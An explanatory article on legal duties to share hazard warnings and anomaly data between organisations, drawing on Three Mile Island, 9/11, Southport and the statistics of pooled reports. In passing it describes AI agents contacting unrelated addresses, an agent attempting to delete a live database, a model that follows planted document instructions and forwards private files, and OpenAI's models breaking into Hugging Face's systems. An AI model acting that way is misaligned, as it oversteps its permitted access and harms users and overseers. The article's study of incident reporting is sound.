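# Legal duties to share warnings and anomaly data between separate organisations

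## What anomaly data is and who holds it

A sharing duty is a legal obligation to pass specified information to another organisation. Lawmakers impose such duties where one organisation may hold early signs of a danger to others. For example, an airline may find a crack in a part that other airlines also use, or a hospital may notice that patients react badly to a new drug. Sharing duties are common in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and finance, and governments have begun to place them on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They are meant to bring together signs of a coming harm, which are often scattered across several organisations, none of which sees enough to act.

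### Anomaly data, near misses and incidents

*Anomaly data* are records of events that depart from what people expected and that may, alone or combined, point to a hazard (a condition that could lead to harm). The term "anomaly" comes from engineering. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as any condition that deviates from expectations, whether those are based on a written specification or only on someone's experience. Experience is included because many early signs of a hazard break no written rule.

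At an AI developer, anomaly data might be a log entry showing that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) contacted an internet address unrelated to its task. Satellite operators collect similar records. *Satellite Anomalies* (Galvan, Hemenway and colleagues, 2014) describes faults ranging from a temporary error in a minor subsystem to the loss of the whole mission. An operator's note of one temporary error is anomaly data even if the satellite recovers within the hour.

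A log entry alone is rarely enough for investigators. They also need to know what the user asked for, what the agent did before and after the logged event, and whether someone had recently changed the agent's permissions. They may need the company's own documents, such as the list of safeguards it believed were in place.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because a person or safeguard stopped it. For example, a permission check might block an AI agent's attempt to delete a customer's live database during a test, or a hospital pharmacist might spot a tenfold overdose on a prescription before the patient takes it.

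An *incident* is an event that caused harm or breached a safety or security limit set in a rule. An intruder who copies the weights of a developer's unreleased model (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) has caused an incident. So has a chemical plant that releases more toxic gas than its permit allows, even if nobody falls ill. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) defines safety as protecting people from the AI system and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A security report therefore needs to include more about the attacker than a safety report does.

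Anomaly data are records rather than events such as incidents and near misses. One event may leave records in several places, and a record may sit in a file for months before anyone can tell whether it reflects an incident, a near miss or neither.

Writers on AI disagree about what counts as an "incident". In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD reserves the word for events that led to actual harm and calls potentially harmful events "hazards". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. Other security-critical sectors often do the same, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), and some include malfunctions that hurt nobody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and lists the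 border between incident and near miss among the open questions. A rule that makes "incidents" reportable therefore covers near misses only if its own definition includes them.

### How the records of one hazard come apart

Anomaly records can be scattered even among organisations that do the same work. Each satellite operator logs the faults of its own satellites, and when Galvan and colleagues studied the industry, no central database covering many different satellites was both detailed and widely available.

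With AI, information is also divided along the supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a developer that trains a model, one or more deployers that adapt it to a particular job, users who put it to work, and recipients who are affected but had no part in producing the effects. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how others will use it, and the user may never have heard of those limitations. Each participant generally sees only the components it manages, not those further up or down the chain (*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, 2026).

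Information about a risk can be split between organisations even when nobody is hiding it. Reed and colleagues point out that a company may not know it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when separately built parts are combined. For example, a model that tends to follow instructions it finds inside documents is a nuisance in a chat window, but once a deployer connects it to a mail account, a stranger's message can make it forward private files. The developer has test results about the tendency, the deployer knows about the mail account, and the person whose files leaked may have the only record of the harm.

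How widely the records are scattered depends on how many companies share the work. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes two arrangements. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and runs the application. Microsoft hosts a model developed by the French company Mistral, and other firms build applications on it. Six parties around an AI system typically hold the following records, though a contract or special access can let any of them see more.

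| Party | What it typically sees | What it typically cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and test results; known flaws; its own staff's use of the model; prompts and answers, if it serves the model itself | What customers connect the model to; effects outside the conversation; the same person's use of other models |
| Cloud host, which rents out the computers | Bills; type of chips and hours of use; power draw; volume of network traffic | Training data; test results; the customers of other hosts |
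| Deployer, which builds the model into a product | Its own settings and added tools; its users' activity and complaints | Flaws known only to the developer; the same fault at other deployers |
| Outside evaluator | The model's answers to the evaluator's tests | Live internal systems; whatever else the developer keeps closed |
| Victim of misuse | The damage; the fraudulent message or the break-in | Whether AI played a part; which model; other victims |
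| Government agency | Reports and complaints it receives; public sources; its own intelligence | Most company logs; reports that went to other agencies |

A developer that serves its own model has the fullest record of how it is used. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen inputs and outputs, and slower monitors that analyse stored logs afterwards. But that record doesn't show what happens outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ring that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already been defrauded. OpenAI's investigators could read what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but they could not confirm the losses. The FBI and at least one law firm that the ring had impersonated issued their own alerts.

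In another case in the same publication, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. If the user had not come back, OpenAI would have had only a record of the refused request. A developer that publishes a model's weights sees even less, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the records of use may end up with many small hosts.

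Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists data that cloud hosts already collect for commercial reasons, including hardware configuration, chip-hours, power draw and network bandwidth. A host could probably use such data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computation the job took, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*. It could not check what went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Each host also sees only the work done on its own machines, so if a developer divides its work between two hosts, neither sees all of it. Some hosts offer access to models as well as computers. Prompts and answers then pass through their machines, but customers expect them to keep that traffic private.

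When a deployer uses a vendor's software, one organisation may store the data while another controls it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants. Workday has argued that its customers possess the applicant data, although the data are stored on Workday's servers. Customers who received subpoenas have sent the plaintiffs back to Workday. A duty on "whoever holds the data" would have to specify whether holding means storing the data or controlling it.

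*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers, without access to the developer's live systems. The developer largely decides whether they see more, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Evaluators have recently begun working inside developers' offices, in one case to investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

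Victims may have the only direct evidence of harm. Sidhu and colleagues observe that some effects are too diffuse for developers or deployers to detect, and come to light only if the people affected speak up. But someone who receives a fluent fraudulent letter cannot tell whether a machine wrote it, or which one. Government agencies know little about how people use AI systems and with what results, which Stein and colleagues see as a reason for governments to start asking companies for specific data. An agency may still hold information that no company has, such as intelligence about an attacker.

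### Four directions

Information about a hazard can move between a company and an authority, in either direction (*vertical sharing*), or between organisations of the same kind, such as rival companies or two agencies (*horizontal sharing*).

Suppose an AI developer has closed the account of someone who repeatedly asked its model how to break into a certain brand of remote-control unit. A water company runs its pumps with that brand and has logged a few failed logins at night, which its staff blamed on a forgetful engineer. A national cybersecurity agency has learned from a foreign partner that the unit has an unrepaired flaw. None of the three organisations has much reason to raise the alarm, but anyone who saw all three records would suspect that somebody was preparing to attack waterworks.

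If the developer or the water company tells the agency what it has seen, information moves from company to authority. The developer could also warn the water company directly, which would be company to company, but it doesn't know which water companies use the unit. Information can move from authority to company if the agency tells the water company about the flaw. It can also move from authority to authority if the agency alerts the water inspectorate, a fourth body that has no anomaly data of its own but has a list of every waterworks that uses the unit.

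"Reporting" usually refers only to the first of these movements. In its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, uses "incident reporting" for one-way reports, typically from industry to an authority, made after the event and within a fixed time, and "information sharing" for continuous exchange in several directions. A country can have strict incident reporting and very little information sharing.

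### Duty, gateway and voluntary agreement

Sharing in each direction can rest on a legal duty, an information gateway, a voluntary agreement, or none of these. An organisation under a duty breaks the law if it withholds the information. An *information gateway* is a legal permission to pass on information that the holder would otherwise have to keep confidential, and the holder decides whether to use it. A voluntary agreement sets out who will send what to whom, but it cannot by itself lift a legal ban on disclosure.

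Gateways matter most to public authorities. The Law Commission's *Data Sharing between Public Bodies* (2014) explains that under the law of England and Wales, a public body needs a legal power to share information. A private company needs no such power and can disclose information unless a rule forbids it. The Commission, which advises on law reform, also uses "gateway" for the rarer provisions that compel disclosure, which are duties in the sense used here. Most gateways only permit sharing, and a holder may have too little incentive to share if it would bear the burden while someone else benefits. Gateways may also limit who can receive the information, what the recipient can use it for, and whether the recipient can pass it on.

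Discretion to share information can come with official expectations about how it is used. Britain has legislated for a gateway through which public authorities can confirm facts about a person to registered identity-checking companies, at that person's request. OfDIA's *The information gateway* (2026), from the government office in charge, encourages authorities to share where possible and expects them to explain a refusal, but the authority still considers each request and decides. Memoranda of understanding and protocols are weaker than a gateway. HMRC, Britain's tax authority, tells its staff that these agreements often set out the procedure for using a gateway but have no statutory force and give no authority to disclose.

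A rule can impose a duty to share information in one direction and leave the other three open. Suppose the law requires water companies to report suspicious logins to the cybersecurity agency. The rule does not apply to the developer, which may keep the closed account to itself. The agency may have the legal power to warn water companies but no duty to do so, and if the foreign partner disclosed the flaw in confidence, the agency's lawyers may advise against sharing it. Whether the agency can brief the inspectorate depends on a separate power. The developer and the water company could agree to exchange warnings, but neither knows that it has anything to exchange. If the water company complied with its duty, the agency would know about both the failed logins and the flaw, but the water company would still not know about the flaw and would continue to blame its engineer.

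## Why warnings held by separate organisations are not put together

After a disaster, public inquiries often find that several organisations held warnings and that nobody put them together. The reasons fall into four groups: nobody noticed that an event was a warning, somebody noticed but did not pass it on, somebody believed that the rules forbade passing it on, or the warning reached others but nobody combined it with what they already knew. A sharing duty can make people pass on what they know, and it can remove a legal bar to doing so. It does much less about warnings that nobody notices or that recipients do not combine with other information.

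### Warnings that nobody notices

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner classified the findings of public inquiries into three disasters in the British Isles. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people. At Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, an express train hit a slow road transporter on an automatic level crossing. In 1973, fire swept through Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man.

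Turner listed the features these cases shared: rigid beliefs inside institutions, a decoy problem that distracted from the real one, neglect of complaints from outsiders, difficulties in handling information, strangers who made the hazard worse, breaches of regulations, and a tendency to play down danger as it emerged. Aberfan is the plainest example of neglecting outsiders, as the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school three years before the slide.

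In Turner's model, people start with shared beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. Events that do not fit those beliefs then build up unnoticed during what Turner called the incubation period. This lasts until another event sets off the disaster and reveals how the earlier ones were connected. Rescue comes next, and people revise their beliefs only later. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on this work, quotes the judgement that the three accidents "had been incubating for a number of years".

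Turner later studied 84 British accident reports published over eleven years. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) reports that the organisations often had the information they needed but did not use it. The information was buried in irrelevant material or arrived only once the crisis had begun. Some recipients dealt with it passively, and others failed to put the pieces together.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a history of the Japanese attack of December 1941, explains why even people looking for a warning may miss it. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of clues that are irrelevant or point elsewhere. In the autumn of 1941, officers in Washington read a decoded diplomatic message asking the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor, but they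 did not send it to the commanders in Hawaii. Tokyo was asking about shipping in other ports too, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia or on the Soviet Union.

Expectations also affected what American officials noticed in the summer of 2001. The 9/11 Commission (2004) recalled that earlier surprise attacks on the United States had come from major powers, whereas a group smaller than a platoon carried out the attacks of 11 September. Most of that summer's threat reports concerned targets overseas, and officials presumed that the vague ones did too. Foreign intelligence agencies were watching for threats abroad and domestic agencies were waiting for signs of terrorist cells already settled in the country, so nobody, according to the Commission, was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets.

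Division of labour can hide a warning even in a careful organisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each specialist sees one part of the work, and reports get shorter as they go up the hierarchy, so the people in charge can miss a danger that no one has tried to conceal. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had judged the damage acceptable each time. The evening before the launch, Thiokol engineers argued against flying in the cold, but the senior officials who gave the final approval did not hear about their objections.

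Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and staff asked three times for images of the damage. According to Choo, the mission's managers cancelled all three requests, partly because the requests had not gone through the proper channels and partly because the managers did not think foam could threaten the shuttle.

A duty to share warnings cannot help if the organisation holding a warning does not recognise it as one. Lawmakers can partly solve this by making observable events reportable, such as a valve sticking open, so that the organisation need not decide what the event means. Someone else then has to interpret the report and tell the people at risk.

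### Warnings that stay with the holder

A reactor of the type used at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, relies on water under high pressure to carry heat away from its core. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve opens, and it should close once the pressure falls. If it sticks open, the reactor loses water. But operators normally watch the water level in a tank called the pressurizer, and that level can rise at the same time. Operators may then conclude that the reactor has too much water and turn down the emergency pumps that are keeping the core covered.

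Operators made this mistake in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In that near miss, the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and someone closed a second valve behind the stuck relief valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same mistake led to severe core damage at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, traced what had happened to the lesson between the two events.

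Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, was the first to have the warning. After an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant, one of its engineers wrote in an internal memorandum that if the plant had been at full power, the core would quite possibly have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer asked the company to give operators more precise instructions, but the request "fell between the cracks", in the words of the Kemeny Commission. In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a publicly owned power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of the same problem. The company took nine months to answer and never told the utilities that bought its reactors about the concern. It also did not tell them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

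The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator, had also investigated Davis-Besse. In January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make such a mistake. An NRC inspector raised the matter that year, made no progress for about five months, and then went directly to two of the agency's commissioners. They took it seriously, but the meeting was one week before the accident. The NRC had also published an account of Davis-Besse, but it was headed "valve malfunction" and didn't mention that the operators had interrupted the emergency cooling.

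On 28 March 1979 the relief valve at Three Mile Island opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had shut. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water escaped for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

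Problems went unreported partly because manufacturers and plant owners often stood to lose money by reporting them. A report could bring stricter rules, and nobody knew which of them would have to pay. The NRC's main offices also exchanged little information with one another.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants had a duty to report important events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC accumulated an enormous amount of information this way but had no systematic way to search it for signs of danger. Its inspection office relied on individuals to remember earlier events. The duty required plants to inform the regulator, but the operators at Three Mile Island needed a warning from the regulator or the manufacturer. A duty on either of them to warn every owner of a similar reactor would have addressed that gap.

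Such a warning might still have got lost at the plant. Analysts without a nuclear background sorted the reports that Three Mile Island received about other plants. Their summaries sometimes took several months to reach the right person, who might not look at them for several more, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on the subject. The company that ran Three Mile Island misread Babcock & Wilcox's 1978 analysis of one kind of small leak and wrote the mistake into the emergency procedure. The plant had also had a stuck relief valve a year before the accident, after which it installed the misleading light. The Kemeny Commission said that the senior engineer's warning could have prevented the accident "if heeded", but the plant's record gives reason to doubt that it would have been. After the accident the industry founded its own body to circulate such lessons.

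### Warnings that the holder believes it may not share

The CIA, the US foreign intelligence agency, became aware of two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, twenty months before the attacks. In January 2000 it tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. In March a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none acted on it. The agency did not tell the FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States, about Mihdhar's visa or put him on the State Department's watchlist. The State Department had its own record of a visa for Hazmi, issued in the same city and at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. According to the 9/11 Commission, it would have found the record promptly if anyone had asked.

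In January 2001, an informant who worked with both the CIA and the FBI identified a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship USS Cole in Yemen. This linked Mihdhar to a man the FBI was already hunting. But the informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer usually did not translate for the FBI agent working alongside. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not read. The 9/11 Commission used the episode to show that even people who wish each other well can fail to share information.

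On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane" and "Dave", met FBI agents in New York who were investigating the Cole bombing. Jane showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and why the people in them had been under surveillance. Jane had found intelligence reports that tied Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. But the reports carried a notice that forbade sharing them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not share them.

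Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad, but volunteered none of it at the meeting. He later told investigators that a CIA analyst had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

The two men's presence in the country was discovered only in late August. "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, had been reviewing the old cables in her free time at a colleague's request. On 21 August she found the one about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood what it meant. Three days later, both men were on the watchlist. Jane then asked the FBI's New York office to look for Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

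One of the agents on the Cole case read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane replied that he could not because of "the wall", the FBI's name for the rules that separated intelligence information from criminal cases. She also believed he had to destroy his copy of the request. In the Commission's view, everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the existing Cole investigation, and the agency that had gathered the intelligence had already approved sharing it with him. Instead, the search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

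In August 2001, staff acted on a prohibition that did not apply. People who cannot work out whether a rule permits disclosure have good reason to refuse, because they may lose their jobs for an improper disclosure but rarely for an unhelpful silence. The 9/11 Commission observed that there were no punishments for failing to share. A legal duty to share would change that incentive, provided that it stated plainly which confidentiality rules it overrides. It might have made Dave answer the agents' questions in June, but it would not have helped with the facts Jane did not know or made the New York office treat the search as urgent. The US government rewrote many of its sharing rules after the attacks.

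Other warnings stalled inside the FBI, though no law blocked them. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. He recommended listing the schools, contacting them, discussing the theory with other intelligence agencies and obtaining visa data on applicants. The managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks. In August agents in Minneapolis became suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Headquarters would not let them give their full report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their supervisor sent an agent to the local FAA office in person, but the FAA seems not to have acted on what he said.

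### Warnings passed on but not combined

During 2001 the CIA also received three reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. In April it was studying a man known only as Mukhtar, who seemed to be plotting terrorist activities. A report in June described Mohammed as recruiting people to travel abroad, including to the United States. On 28 August a cable stated that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. Nobody connected the three reports. One branch of the agency was trying to capture Mohammed, but no unit had the job of working out what new information about him might mean.

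After 2001 the usual remedy was more sharing, and a plot in 2009 tested it. On Christmas Day Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear, but they failed to explode properly. About five weeks earlier, his father had told American officials in Nigeria that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy passed this on, and it went into a database at the National Counterterrorism Center, which the government had set up in 2004 to bring such reports together. The intelligence agencies had also learned that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks and working with a Nigerian.

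The White House review of the plot, published in January 2010, found that analysts at the CIA and at the centre could have seen all of this information but did not connect it. The relevant details were scattered among many other reports, and nobody had taken responsibility for following up the threat. Because Abdulmutallab's name was misspelled, the State Department at first believed he had no valid visa. A further duty to share would have produced more reports without making anyone responsible for comparing them.

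Recipients can also ignore a clear warning. In January 1995 Singapore's futures exchange sent two formal letters to a subsidiary of Barings, a British merchant bank, about a possible breach of the exchange's rules and about whether the subsidiary could cover its trading losses. According to Choo, nobody at Barings investigated, and a trader's hidden losses bankrupted the bank the next month.

Britain's Southport Inquiry (2026) examined a failure involving many more organisations. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, near Liverpool. Schools, police, social services, mental health services and Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, had all dealt with him since 2019. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Adrian Fulford, said information sharing was often poor, both between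 the agencies and within them.

Some information changed as it passed between organisations. In 2019 the boy told police that he had taken a knife to school ten times, wanting to kill somebody, and that he was fairly certain he would have used it. According to The Justice Gap, the police did not tell the school about this intention, and they reported to the local safeguarding hub, where agencies pool concerns about children, only that he "may" use the knife "if things escalated". That December he went back to the school with weapons and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick.

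Other information reached the organisations, but staff did not read it or later overlooked it. When the boy changed schools in March 2022, his old school sent information about him to the new one, where nobody opened it until after the murders. Two council services recorded in January 2021 that he had seriously assaulted his father. By August, council staff looking into the boy's allegations of violence by his father were no longer taking that assault into account.

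The Southport Inquiry considered an incident on 17 March 2022 the most marked result of warnings not being put together. Police found the boy on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The inquiry concluded that if the agencies had known his history even moderately well, he would have been arrested, and officers would probably have searched his home and found the seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin. In *Statement from Chief Constable Sacha Hatchett*, Lancashire's chief constable accepted that officers had missed an opportunity to arrest him.

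Yet these agencies had sent one another many warnings. One school referred the boy to Prevent three times. The police repeatedly reported him to the safeguarding hub, considered their role complete once they had done so, and did not routinely hear what happened next. Fulford's most important conclusion was that no organisation took responsibility for the risk the boy posed to others. Each passed the case on and ended or reduced its own involvement. A duty to refer could make this worse, because staff could fulfil it just by sending a form.

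The 9/11 Commission had similarly found that nobody was firmly in charge of the case in each of its examples. It said that phrases such as "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" described the symptoms of this problem. A law that requires organisations to share warnings can deal with the problem only if it also requires a named recipient to compare the reports and decide what to do. Fulford's 67 recommendations include considering a shared risk-assessment tool for all public services, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure*.

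### Is the pattern visible only in hindsight?

Members of an inquiry know the outcome, which may make scattered facts look more like warnings than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar episodes, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than other participants did. Knowing the outcome also changed which details they thought mattered, and they were largely unaware of its influence. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

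*Barry Turner* quotes a related complaint from the sociologist Charles Perrow that accident investigators examine systems that failed but not similar ones that did not. Nobody on the 9/11 Commission's staff could say how many memos like the one from Phoenix had led nowhere. Turner, whose own theory rests on inquiry reports, warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

Richard Betts, a political scientist who studies intelligence, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some failures of warning are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and a reform that removes one weakness tends to create another. For example, analysts who raise the alarm on thinner evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and their superiors will learn to ignore the warnings. Betts also thought that many failures lay with leaders who did not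 act on what they had heard, and better procedures for analysts would not fix that.

Documents written before the event, by people who did not yet know the outcome, are the best reply to Fischhoff. More than a year before Three Mile Island, the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum described the damage that a stuck valve could do at full power. An engineer at another organisation independently analysed the same problem. In June 2001 the FBI agents in New York asked the right questions, and in August the agent Jane had excluded from the search wrote to her that "someday someone will die".

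The 9/11 Commission also made some allowance for hindsight. It did not believe that prompt action on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though it thought such action might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. It said investigators might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, because the two men were using their real names, but would have needed luck as well as skill. The Southport Inquiry was more confident about what a search in March 2022 would have revealed, so its finding deserves more caution. Many teenagers who frighten their teachers never kill anyone, and an inquiry into one who did cannot show how often teenagers with the same warning signs do not go on to kill.

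Betts's argument is strongest where someone is hiding a plan and the evidence is unlike anything seen before. It applies less well to faults that recur in similar equipment. Nine relief valves had stuck open before Three Mile Island, and an engineer with the records of every plant could have calculated how often valves stuck and checked what the operators did each time. Keeping records of anomalies that came to nothing alongside those that ended in harm can also answer Perrow's complaint.

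## What pooling adds and why voluntary sharing falls short

An engineer with records from every plant can detect a change that would look like chance in any one plant's records. Simple arithmetic shows how much pooling helps and how much of that benefit is lost when organisations stay out, as many do when the law doesn't require them to share.

### Counting events of one kind

Suppose ten organisations use the same equipment, and each averages one odd event a quarter. A faulty software update then doubles that average to two. If events happen independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k events is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, where m is the average. With an average of one, the chance of no events is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. An organisation that sees two events therefore learns little, because it would see at least two in about one quarter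 in four even without the fault.

If all ten organisations pool their records, they expect ten events in an ordinary quarter and about twenty after the faulty update. Twenty or more would occur by chance in about 0.35% of ordinary quarters. The advantage of pooling shrinks quickly if some organisations do not take part.

| Organisations in the pool | Events expected | Events seen | Chance of seeing that many or more if nothing has changed |
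|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.35% |

A false alarm of this size would occur about once in 70 years with all ten in the pool, but about once every three years with only three.

Pooling also reveals the change sooner. To have equally few false alarms, a single organisation would have to ignore any quarter with fewer than five events. After the rate doubled, it would record five or more in only 5% of quarters, whereas the pool would record twenty or more in 53%. A single organisation would need two and a half years of records to match what the pool collects in one quarter.

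Duplicate reports can spoil this result. One fault in an AI agent may leave records with the developer, the cloud host and the deployer, and if all three report it, one event may be counted three times. Suppose thirteen events occur, and two organisations report each of the first seven while only one reports each of the other six. A clearing house (a body that collects reports from many organisations, compares them and sends back what it finds) then receives twenty reports. But thirteen or more events would arise by chance 21% of the time, so there is no reason for alarm. The clearing house can avoid counting the same event twice only if the reports contain enough detail, such as times and serial numbers, to match them.

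The result also changes if the events share a cause. Suppose each brief failure of a cloud service sets off an odd event at two of the organisations that use it. Twenty events would then come from ten failures, when five is normal. The chance of that many failures is about 3%, nine times the figure for independent events.

A pooled total can hide a problem that affects only one organisation. If that organisation's rate rises to five events a quarter and the others' rates stay the same, the pool receives about fourteen reports. Even if no rate had risen, the pool would receive at least that many by chance 14% of the time, but the affected organisation would have good reason to worry about its own count. Analysts therefore need to see each organisation's count as well as the total.

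### Combining signs of different kinds

In the waterworks example, the developer, the water company and the agency each held a different kind of sign, so the signs could not be combined by counting them. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such signs. It starts with the odds that the hazard is real and multiplies them by how many times more likely each sign is if the hazard is real than if it is not.

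Suppose the hazard has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999. Each of the three organisations holds a sign that is ten times more likely if the hazard is real than if it is not. One sign raises the odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Two signs raise the probability to about 9%, and all three raise the odds to 1,000 to 999, or about 50%. If an investigation costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, it is worthwhile above a probability of 5%. An organisation that knows only of its own sign would therefore be right not to investigate, even though the three signs together justify an investigation.

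Multiplying in this way is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that, whether or not the hazard is real, one organisation having a sign does not make it more likely that another has one. If all three organisations have heard the same rumour, they have one sign between them and the probability is still 1%. Even partial overlap lowers the probability sharply. If the first sign is known and the second and third are then each only twice as likely with a real hazard as without one, the probability is about 4%, but an analyst who assumed independence would have put it at 50%.

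Analysts also need to know which organisations looked and found nothing. Suppose a warning sign appears at half of all organisations when a hazard is real and at 5% when it is not. Among sixty organisations, about thirty would see the sign if the hazard were real, and about three if it were not. An analyst who heard only from those three would be alarmed until learning that the other fifty-seven had looked and found nothing.

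### Why organisations share too little

An organisation that shares a warning has to pay someone to prepare it. Sharing may also embarrass the organisation, lead to a lawsuit or help a rival. Most of the benefit goes to others, who would gladly have paid for the warning if they had known it existed.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that two firms may refuse to share information even when they are not rivals and sharing would not embarrass them. In their model, each firm protects one set of data and loses a fixed amount L if someone breaks in. It spends x on security and passes on a fraction θ of the resulting information to the other firm. The probability P of a break-in falls as the firm spends more and as it receives more information, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. Each firm chooses x to minimise its expected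 cost, P × L + x. The model makes sharing easier than it usually is by assuming that passing on information costs nothing in itself and that neither firm gains from a break-in at the other.

If an outside body could enforce sharing at no cost, both firms would be better off. In the simplest version of the model, each dollar's worth of information a firm receives from the other replaces a dollar of its own spending. If two firms would each spend $10 million alone, sharing half of what they learn would let each spend about $6.7 million for the same protection.

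When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share, however, the only equilibrium was for both to share nothing. The more one firm shares, the less the other needs to spend on its own security, which leaves it with less information to share in return. A firm that shares slightly raises its own costs, and it gains only from what the other firm decides to share.

Even with compulsory sharing, the two firms in this model together spend too little on security, because each ignores the benefit of its work to the other. In one numerical example, a firm that began to receive information cut its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units. Its total costs fell, but the probability of a break-in rose from 0.185% to 0.194%. A sharing duty could similarly lead companies to look less hard for anomalies because they expect others to find them.

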